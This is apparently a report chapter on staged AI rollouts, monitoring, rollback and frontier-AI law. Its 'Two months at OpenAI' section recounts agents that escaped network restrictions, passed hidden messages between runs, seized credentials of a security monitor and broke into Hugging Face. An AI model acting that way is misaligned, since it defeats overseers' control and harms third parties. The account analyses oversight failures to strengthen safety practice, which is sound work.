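Staging works best when the organisation can withdraw the new version, and publishing a model's weights removes that option. Suppose people run copies of an open model for a million tasks a day and it fails seriously once in 100,000 tasks. If the developer publishes a corrected version but 20 per cent of use stays on the old one, two serious failures a day will continue indefinitely. The developer can stage the release by offering the model on its own servers first and publishing the weights later. But it cannot learn from use on its servers what people could do by retraining the model, so it has to test that separately, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

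Harm may appear only after a stage has ended. paddo points out that showing a change to 5 per cent of users for six hours will not reveal a problem that appears only in complaints three weeks later. With a three-week lag, the system that does a million tasks a day would have about 210 serious failures at full release, or about two at 1 per cent of traffic, before anyone understood the first one. If the firm cannot wait three weeks, it needs an earlier warning sign, such as a daily review of randomly chosen tasks.

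Withdrawing a version does not reverse what it has already done. paddo lists sent emails, posted messages and transferred money as changes that cannot be undone. A firm should therefore grant permission for these actions last, after working out how to correct a mistake.

Early users may also differ from later ones. Suppose an assistant fails once in 1,000 tasks in Spanish and almost never in English. If Spanish accounts for 1 per cent of tasks in the first stage and 20 per cent at full release, the overall failure rate will be about 20 times higher at full release. Choosing the first users at random avoids this problem. A firm that starts with volunteers should compare their requests with everyone else's before relying on the results.

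Even a random sample cannot reveal faults that depend on scale. A trading agent used by 1 per cent of customers may have no effect on prices, but if every customer used it, the agents could all sell at once and cause a crash. Li and colleagues assume that one person's result does not depend on which version other people have, which is not true in this case. A firm can simulate many agents together before widening the release, and limit their combined activity.

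Evidence from a staged rollout also becomes less reliable over time. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a program that works until a driver update leaves it with too little memory, a fault that no earlier stage could have revealed.

Commercial pressure can cause a staged rollout to expand by date rather than by results. Li and colleagues mention that Apple's App Store offers phased releases on a fixed seven-day schedule. That is convenient for routine updates, but a riskier system would keep reaching more users unless someone found a reason to stop it. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy takes the opposite approach, in which a pilot can't advance if it misses a benchmark.

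A firm can copy that rule by keeping each stage at its current size until a named person confirms that the system has done enough tasks, the detection lag has passed and no condition for holding or withdrawal applies. It should also limit how many times a team can repeat a failed stage without changing anything, because a version with a 5 per cent chance of passing each attempt has a 23 per cent chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

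## Watching the live system and stopping it

A staged rollout limits how many people an unnoticed fault can reach, but someone still has to notice the fault, work out what it means and stop the system. The organisation has to prepare for this before release. As paddo points out, an off switch helps only if engineers have already built it in, because adding one during an outage means releasing new software to a failing system.

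### Signals, thresholds and people

Each signal that the organisation logs needs a threshold, someone who must respond and a first action that staff have already practised. For the refund assistant, the plan might look like this:

| Signal | Threshold | Who responds | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment above the assistant's limit | Any | Automatic | Block all payments and call the engineer on duty |
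| Attempt to reach a system outside its permissions | Any | Automatic | Stop the assistant and save its logs |
| Complaints about wrong refunds | 20 in a day | Engineer on duty, within an hour | Make staff approve every payment |
| Errors in a daily sample of 50 refunds | 3 | Head of operations, the same day | Return to the previous version |
| Missing log data | 10 minutes | Automatic | Let the assistant draft refunds but not pay them |

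The first two events should never happen, so one is enough to trigger a response. Complaints arrive even when the system works well, and their threshold is a compromise between false alarms and delay. Suppose the firm normally gets ten a day, varying at random, and a fault doubles the average to 20:

| Threshold | False alarms | Average time to an alarm once the fault begins |
|---|---|---|
| 15 complaints in a day | About every 12 days | 1.1 days |
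| 20 | About every 10 months | 1.9 days |
| 25 | Less than once in 50 years | 6.4 days |

The system also must not be able to access the tools that monitor it. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the agents in the mid-2026 incident at OpenAI obtained credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool.

### From the first sign to an effective stop

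The time it takes to make a failing system safe has three parts. The detection lag ends when someone recognises the problem. Then someone with authority has to decide what to do, and the decision has to take effect. While all this happens, the harm grows:

expected harm = failure rate × uses per day × total lag in days × average cost of a failure

Suppose an update makes the refund assistant pay the wrong amount in 1 per cent of cases, and each error costs the firm $200. At 3,000 requests a day, the firm loses $6,000 a day. Staff take six days to recognise the problem, one day to decide to switch the assistant off and two hours to do it.

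| Improvement | Total lag | Wrong payments | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 days 2 hours | 213 | $42,500 |
| Switch off in seconds instead of two hours | 7 days | 210 | $42,000 |
| Decide in an hour instead of a day | 6 days 3 hours | 184 | $36,750 |
| Recognise the problem in one day instead of six | 2 days 2 hours | 63 | $12,500 |

The formula assumes a steady failure rate and steady use, so it understates the loss if the firm is expanding the release. The firm can also cut the loss before its engineers understand the fault. If it sends 90 per cent of requests to staff, the daily loss falls from $6,000 to $600.

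*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals, includes the time from detection to containment among five criteria for judging AI systems. This measures how fast a response team works once it knows about a problem. If "detection" means recognizing the problem, the measure leaves out six of the seven days in this example, so a firm should also record the date of the first sign.

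### How much a monitor misses

If a monitor has a 20 per cent chance of catching each failure, independently of the others, an average of five failures (1 ÷ 0.2) will occur up to and including the first one it catches. The number varies a lot, and there is an 11 per cent chance that the monitor will miss the first ten.

Failures continue between the monitor's first catch and the effective stop. If the system fails ten times a day, the monitor catches one failure in five, and the response takes two days, then on average five failures occur up to and including the first catch and 20 more before the stop, for a total of 25. Doubling the catch rate would prevent 2.5 of them, while halving the response time would prevent ten. When failures are rare, the catch rate matters more. If the system fails once a month, the monitor takes five months on average to catch a failure, so responding a day faster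 makes little difference.

A monitor's catch rate depends partly on how much of the system's use it covers. One that watches 80 per cent of use and catches a quarter of the failures there catches one in five overall. At that rate, the first failure to be caught is on average the fifth to occur, assuming every failure has the same chance of being caught. If the monitor always catches one type of failure and never the others, the others can continue indefinitely.

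False alarms make staff slower to recognise real failures. Suppose agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which ten are serious failures. If the monitor catches two of the ten and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless actions, staff get about 102 alerts. Only two are real, so someone who dismissed every alert would be right 98 per cent of the time.

Developers have machines sort the alerts before staff see them. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers ahead of the human response: probes of the model's internal activity, a second model that reviews its work, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. Every layer that filters out false alarms can also discard real ones. If each of the four layers passed on 90 per cent of the real failures it received, staff would see about 66 per cent of them.

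### Two months at OpenAI

The Hugging Face incident is a well-documented case of a long detection lag. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got around network restrictions, communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and compromised parts of both companies' systems. No person directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September 2026 brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established. Most of these dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

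| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves its first unauthorised message for other agents |
| Late May | An internal team notices such messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and staff on duty let the evaluation continue |
| 5–8 July | Security staff repair the affected service, evaluations resume and the agents regain internet access |
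| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in publicly |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the evaluations |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in, tells Hugging Face and discloses its role |

Staff saw signs of the problem in May but understood their wider significance only after an audit in July, a lag that Rosenbacke and colleagues put at about two months. OpenAI began stopping the evaluations the same day it recognised the problem, so almost all of the delay was in recognising it.

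This affects how much credit OpenAI's later improvements deserve. The company can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞. In November it introduced Control Room, which OpenAI's *Safety* news page describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads. In July, a faster off switch would have saved hours at most. More usefully, OpenAI now stops a training job automatically if its monitors detect that the model has reached the internet. The agents first reached the internet in May, so a similar rule covering that run could have cut the lag from weeks to minutes if the monitor had detected the access.

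OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance, although another team had seen the activity in May. If responders had been required to search a shared log of odd behaviour before closing an incident, they might have connected the outage to that activity. The repair also happened to erase the agents' messages. Firms should copy such evidence before resetting a system.

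The 27 June alert came about two weeks before the main break-in. Pausing the evaluation then until someone could explain the alert would probably have prevented much of the damage. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". But the decision looks easier in hindsight than it was, and judging it fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts had been harmless.

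Outsiders can notice a problem before the developer does. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. There may have been earlier chances to raise the alarm, since the agents first hijacked user accounts on the site in May, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). A developer therefore needs a way for outsiders to report strange activity, and someone on duty to match those reports with its own logs.

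Faster recognition may not be enough for future systems. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can keep control of agents that are more capable and better at hiding what they do. The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it doesn't treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

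In October, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reported gaps in what OpenAI's internal monitoring covered in July. OpenAI responded that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have more control over what their reasoning shows.

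By November, OpenAI was monitoring most uses of its models, including every internal use that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Wider coverage addresses METR's criticism better than the institute's, because a monitor that covers every run can still be wrong about what the agent is doing. Developers also need limits that don't depend on interpreting the model's reasoning, such as blocked network access and permissions that the agent cannot change.

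### Deciding to stop

The person on duty needs the power to stop the system without first finding a senior manager. They can decide by comparing the cost of stopping with the expected cost of continuing. If stopping an evaluation for a day costs $50,000 and letting a real break-in continue costs $5 million, stopping is worthwhile when the chance that the alert is real exceeds 50,000 ÷ 5,000,000, or 1 per cent. A responder who followed this rule would usually be stopping for a false alarm, but the decision would still be correct given the cost of missing a real break-in.

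Less disruptive stops need less evidence. OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model pauses only the session in question. OpenAI deliberately made the monitor cautious at first and has since tuned it to interrupt less. A firm could let software pause one agent, let the engineer on duty stop a whole service, and require a named executive to approve the restart.

People also need protection if they stop something unnecessarily. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the example of Toyota's production line, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the factory and nobody may punish them for it. They also describe how a regulator can have strong powers and still fail to use them. The Swiss financial regulator expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

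Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving an outside supervisor at an AI laboratory a written escalation path, from a named senior person to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. Those limits need to be short, because if each of the three steps allowed two days, a system that fails ten times a day would fail another 60 times before the independent body had to respond.

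### Testing the rollback

A rollback returns a live system to an earlier version or withdraws it. The only way to know that a rollback works is to perform one, ideally on the live system at a quiet time, and to measure how long it takes from the order to the last action by the faulty version. After ten successful drills, the chance that the next attempt fails could still be as high as 26 per cent, by the method behind the rule of three.

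Drills should include cases where restoring the earlier version fails or isn't enough. paddo warns that an earlier version may no longer run if engineers have removed data it depends on. They should therefore add the new format without removing the old one, and keep both working until they are sure they won't need to go back. A rollback also has to deal with everything the faulty version started, because switching off an agent doesn't stop other jobs it has launched or remove new passwords it has created.

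OpenAI's repair in early July shows why a firm should check that a stop has worked. The security team removed the exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service, but by 8 July the agents had regained internet access by another route. After a rollback, a firm should keep watching for the original signal, and it should be able to explain what caused the problem before it restarts the system. If it can't, it could restart the system with fewer permissions.

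### Changes with no undo

A rollback cannot undo a sent email or a payment, so paddo recommends writing the code for a correction in advance. A company also cannot roll back a version of a mobile app that people have already installed, but engineers can ship a risky feature switched off and turn it on remotely, which at least lets them turn it off again.

A delay can make some actions reversible. If the refund assistant held each payment for longer than the total lag, the firm could cancel the wrong ones before the money left. With a total lag of just over seven days, customers would probably object to the wait. If the firm recognised faults within a day, as in the last row of the earlier table, a hold of two and a half days would be enough, and the firm could limit it to large refunds.

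A hold does not help with a leak of private data or an attack on another company, because the harm happens at once. The firm has to block those actions in advance or require approval for each one. Monitoring can limit how often such harm recurs, but it detects the first case only after the harm has happened.

### What a good average says about a new condition

Driverless cars have much longer public safety records than AI agents, and they show that a system can be safe on average and still fail in an unfamiliar situation. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

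On 11 November, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month, it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

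These facts are consistent. An analysis of injury crashes would not count a car that drove into a closed road without hitting anything, however dangerous that was. A serious fault that appears only in rare conditions can also have little effect on an average. Suppose one mile in 10,000 involves an unusual road layout, and the cars' injury crash rate there is 100 times the human average. The overall reduction would fall only from 82 to 81 per cent.

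Evidence about the rare condition itself may also be too scarce. If freeway construction closures made up one mile in 100,000, then 270 million miles would include only 2,700 miles of them. Even with no injury crashes in those miles, the rule of three would exclude only rates above one crash per 900 miles, which would be a terrible rate for a car.

The good average still matters when deciding how much to stop. If it holds for ordinary city streets, human drivers have more than five times as many injury crashes there, so taking every Waymo off the road could cause more injuries than it prevented. Pausing freeway rides but not city ones was a sensible compromise. An AI firm can do the same if it has separate switches for each tool and type of task. A refund assistant with an excellent record on domestic refunds could keep handling them while staff took over foreign-currency ones.

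Waymo's case also differs from OpenAI's in who could act. California had the legal power to take the cars off its freeways. Hugging Face could defend its own systems, but it had no power to halt the evaluations that were causing the attack.

### Turning incidents into tests

Engineers should add at least one new test after each incident, because each one reveals a condition that earlier tests missed. OpenAI turned the failures of its long-running model into tests, and found that improving the model's results on them also led to safer behaviour in real use. Replaying an incident reproduces it only approximately, because the model may act differently each time and engineers can only partly reconstruct the original environment, so each situation needs several runs.

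Developers can also tailor a monitor too closely to the last incident. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI used what it had learned to make its monitor better at catching the same kinds of behaviour. Catching that behaviour in the old records is weak evidence that the monitor would catch something new. A firm could write ten variations of an incident, use seven to improve the system, and keep the other three hidden from the engineers for testing.

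The investigation may also reveal a wider cause. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent) in the evaluation that led to the break-in, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. Agents that rarely gave up were getting stuck on problems that may have had no solution. A useful new test would give an agent an impossible task and check whether it stops and reports failure.

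Sharing incident reports helps because no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern, as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes. If a fault appears about once every four years at a typical firm, 20 firms sharing reports would see about five cases a year. The panel points to incident reporting in aviation and medicine as a model, though it doubts that those practices will be enough for more capable agents. Other developers can start testing for a fault as soon as they know about it, whatever the legal deadline for telling regulators. Unresolved findings add to a developer's review debt.

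### What a count of incidents can show

A rising number of incidents may mean that a system is getting worse or that people are getting better at noticing. In this example, the system improves while its record appears to deteriorate:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that occurred | 100 | 50 |
| Share that the firm caught | 10% | 60% |
| Incidents on record | 10 | 30 |

Counts can also change when someone looks again. Anthropic reviewed its evaluation runs and found three cases of models reaching outside systems, then later found a fourth, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. A count of zero is especially hard to interpret. If a system completes 100,000 tasks without a recorded incident, but its monitor catches only one failure in five, the true failure rate could still be 1.5 in 10,000.

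A firm can estimate how many failures it is missing by running two monitors that work in different ways. Suppose one catches 20 failures, the other catches 15, and six appear on both lists. The second monitor caught six of the first one's 20, or 30 per cent. If it catches 30 per cent of all failures, there were 15 ÷ 0.3, or 50, in total. The two lists contain 29 different failures, so both monitors missed about 21. The true number is probably higher if the monitors tend to miss the same kinds of failure.

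The number of stops is just as ambiguous. The payments company Stripe made 5,978 releases of its payment software in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of them, or 18 per cent, according to paddo. That could mean Stripe's safeguards are strict or that too many faulty changes reach release, and some of the rollbacks may have been false alarms. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly argue that frequent stops may reflect careful supervision or weak earlier controls, and that the reasons for the stops are more informative than their number.

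To make its incident figures meaningful, a firm should publish them with the amount of use, the share of planted failures its monitors caught, and the share of stops that proved necessary. For each serious incident, it should give the dates when the first sign appeared, when it recognized the problem, when it decided to stop the system, and when the stop took effect. Fewer incidents would then be good news if the monitors were catching at least as large a share of failures as before.

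## What laws and agreements require before release

California could take Waymo's cars off its freeways because companies need the state's permission to run driverless cars there, but no statute in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom requires a developer to get government approval before releasing a frontier model. Some laws require developers to assess risks, publish documents and report incidents, and the American government reviews certain models under a nominally voluntary scheme. Organisations that buy their AI have fewer AI-specific duties, although the law on negligence, privacy and their own industry still applies.

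### The American review before release

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, provides for a review of models with advanced hacking abilities. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes it in four steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of cyber ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
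2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building falls into that group.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days are a maximum, and the order sets no minimum. This period comes before release to trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and the order sets no further period before public release. The order doesn't restrict internal use, so the developer's staff can work with the model while the government examines it. A model that deceived its users but was poor at hacking would fall outside the review.

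BGR (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, reports that a May draft had allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. In the earlier example based on GPT-4, cutting the time from 90 days to 30 halves the chance of finding a dangerous ability. NSA staff running a prepared test for one kind of ability may well work faster than the example assumes.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, identifies three ways a dangerous model could go undetected. Its developer could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short. The order also does not make clear how agencies will pay for the work.

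Another weakness is that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. Agencies would still make the final decision. The paper also calls for public criteria for trusted partners, since companies that get a powerful model early gain an advantage and nobody can currently check why the government chose them.

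Anthropic and OpenAI have separately agreed to provide the Commerce Department with major new models before and after release, and GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports similar agreements with three more companies. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) leads the evaluations of these models. According to the Congressional Research Service, the original agreements did not require CAISI to tell the public about the tests.

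### A voluntary review or a licence?

Section 3(c) of the order states that the review does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Yet an August report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) found that the administration was regularly preventing frontier releases on unspecified criteria. The Congressional Research Service also reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities.

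The order's wording allows both. Section 3(c) limits only what that section authorises, and another section preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer whose review ran past 30 days could not rely on it in court.

The detailed framework might settle how much choice developers have, but the government has kept it private. An official confirmed on 3 August that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), which calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The article lists as open questions which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, among others. In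 June, Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) had already described the order as voluntary in form with mandatory implications, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) had advised developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release plans.

Conner's label seems right in practice, whatever the legal position, because a developer that cannot safely ignore a refusal effectively needs permission. A proper licensing system would at least have published criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal. Without them, a customer cannot tell whether a model on sale passed the review, failed it or never went through it.

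### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that stop it from breaking into other systems
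- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord is broader than the executive order because it covers training as well as deployment. But the outside auditor checks the controls, and a company could have working controls and still release a model that is too dangerous for those controls. The accord also sets no minimum length or depth for an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checking designed to withstand deception. A signatory could meet the accord's wording with an audit at the lowest level.

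The companies face no legal penalty if they break the agreement, which Trump called "morally binding". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called the agreement only "a start", while David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The agreement's text allows that governments may eventually turn the measures into law. Until then, outsiders could test the signatories' good faith by asking each one to name its auditor and publish the date of its latest audit.

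### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, came into force on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting their affiliates.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risk and the role of any outside evaluators. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by reporting that. The law sets no testing period, and no official has to approve the release.

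SB 53 requires the framework to cover the risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months. This reporting doesn't delay internal use, and a model could do about 90 days of work inside the company before the next summary is due.

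The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue earns that much in under 11 minutes, while one that barely qualifies as large earns it in about 18 hours. The publicity and legal costs that would come with a penalty matter more than the fine itself.

A company can also break the law by failing to follow its own framework. This makes its voluntary promises enforceable, which gives it a reason to promise little. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI disputed the group's reading of the framework. The vagueness that Stelling and colleagues criticised in safety frameworks is therefore also a legal problem, because a prosecutor cannot easily prove that a company violated a vague commitment.

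SB 53 follows the "trust but verify" approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), in which companies decide how to manage risk and disclose their evidence, and public bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and others, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, reviewed the law a year after it passed. It says California still has to settle basic questions about which companies the law covers, how detailed a framework must be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. The report also calls on the state to strengthen outside evaluation and get enough information about serious incidents, which suggests that verification is less developed than disclosure.

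The public cannot yet judge the first year by its incidents, because the state's annual summaries only begin in 2027. From then on, the state's technology department must also review the law's definitions every year. The computing threshold will probably need that review. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations one year could be matched the next by an equally capable model that took about 7 × 10^25 and was therefore exempt.

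New York has enacted the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's law. Large developers will have to publish a framework and report incidents, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has enacted a third law of this kind, SB 315.

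### The European Union

The EU AI Act applies to models on the European market wherever the developer trained them. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold or of learning that it will, which can be well before release. The developer must also test the model, including with adversarial attacks, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

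These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers for breaking them in August 2026. For models that were on sale before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For the developer with $50 billion in revenue, that is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

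Most large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Under that chapter, the developer sends a report on the model and its risks to the Commission's AI Office by the time of release. A developer acting in good faith can send an interim version and take up to 15 more working days to finish.

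Only the Code suggests a minimum time for testers, the 20 working days mentioned earlier. That is about four calendar weeks, close to the American maximum. But it is guidance, so a developer could argue that a shorter test was adequate. Signatories must also normally use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they search for qualified evaluators and find none. The second exception could become important if evaluators remain scarce.

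The AI Office does not have to approve a report before the model is released. After release, it can evaluate the model, and the Commission can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Such an order would work poorly for a model whose weights the public had already downloaded.

It is unclear whether the rules cover purely internal use. The Act's duties mostly apply to models on the market, but the Code expects signatories to assess risk throughout a model's life, including lighter evaluations during training. A developer that kept its strongest model in-house could argue that the rules did not apply to it.

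Separate rules cover high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants or judging creditworthiness, and affect many more organisations. Before selling a system, the provider must show that it meets the Act's standards, usually through its own assessment. Organisations that use the system must monitor it. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but European lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An employer buying a recruitment system today therefore has less legal protection than the Act originally provided for. The refund assistant would probably never count as high-risk.

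### The United Kingdom

Britain has no law requiring developers to test a frontier model before release. The UK AI Security Institute tests models by agreement, so a developer could refuse. The government had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but a speaker in a House of Lords debate complained that the plan had stalled and left companies unsure what to prepare for (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 8th January 2026*, 2026).

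In November 2026, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*, which lists ten gaps. The business secretary opposed mandatory testing in December, so the institute will probably keep relying on developers' cooperation for now. This makes it important for each developer to disclose which of its models the institute did and did not test.

### How soon developers must report an incident

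After release, the laws depend heavily on incident reports, and their deadlines differ:

| Instrument | Ordinary deadline | Other deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | |
| EU Code of Practice | 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 10 days for a death, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

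All of these periods start when the developer knows about the incident, so none of them includes the detection lag. In the Hugging Face incident, 69 days passed between the agents' first unauthorised message and about 20 July, when OpenAI connected them to the break-in. A three-day deadline would have expired around 23 July and a 15-day one around 4 August. A company with poor monitoring therefore gets more time than one that notices at once. Requiring the report to include the date of the first sign would at least show how long detection took.

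It is also unclear whether SB 53 would require a developer to report such a break-in. Three of the law's four types of critical safety incident involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this behavior and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents did evade controls, but lawyers could argue over whether they used deception, what the test was designed to provoke and how much the risk rose.

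The EU's definition raises a different problem. The Act defines a serious incident in terms of an AI system, but it also requires reports from developers of models, which other companies build into systems. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that relying only on the narrow wording would defeat the purpose of this duty, and that the Code supports a broader reading. The argument is persuasive, but a developer facing a fine would have a strong incentive to argue for the narrow reading.

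### Changes made after release

The American review applies only before a covered model is released. The order does not give the government another 30 days when the developer later adds a tool or trains the model further, although the unpublished framework might. The accord's controls are supposed to continue during deployment, but the accord has no rule on which changes need a new check.

SB 53 goes further by requiring a separate transparency report for each "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. But each large developer describes in its framework how it decides whether a change is substantial. Five changes could each be too small to count as substantial but together amount to a new model. New York's law is similar.

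The EU's Code has the most useful rule for this problem. A signatory must update its model report when it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because the model has been trained further or given new tools. If the change is deliberate, the signatory must finish the new assessment before putting the change on the market. The most capable models generally need an updated report at least every six months. Developers therefore have to consider the configured system as well as the weights, but they still make the initial judgment about whether their safety case has weakened.

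The high-risk rules will require a new assessment after a substantial modification. Changes to a system that keeps learning are exempt if the provider planned for them in the first assessment. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can also take on its developer's duties. The Commission's guidance sets the usual threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, a customer would have to use about 10^25 more to reach it, and hardly any customer will.

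These laws and agreements don't cover most of the changes that create a review backlog. When the refund firm connected a second payment tool, its expected loss rose tenfold, yet none of them would require a check of that change. The firm's customers depend instead on its release process, its contracts and the threat of a lawsuit.

### What Microsoft and Amodei want

Two large companies have asked for stronger laws than these. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) called for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Developers and independent evaluators would test them too, with more outside scrutiny as the risk grew. Legislation would also give governments powers in advance to respond in steps, first by asking for information or more tests, then by imposing conditions on deployment, and if necessary by restricting access to computing power.

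Microsoft's plan also covers systems in operation. Every agent would have an accountable owner and only the permissions its task needs, much like the register described earlier, and the most consequential systems would have an external "safety brake" that operators had tested. Reporting critical incidents would be compulsory, while sharing near misses and warning signs would be protected. This distinction is helpful because a company may hide warning signs if reporting them leads to punishment, and the alert that OpenAI's staff set aside on 27 June was only a warning sign at the time.

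Amodei set out five principles for legislation in November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, names them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing the frontier. The fourth is the waiting period discussed earlier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter for investors, describes what the others would involve:

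- Developers would assess every frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would look for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could block a training run as well as a release, through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.
- Outside evaluators would work inside laboratories, as bank supervisors do in banks.
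- An agency could hold back models that reached set levels of ability without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power because it rewards developers for making models safer.

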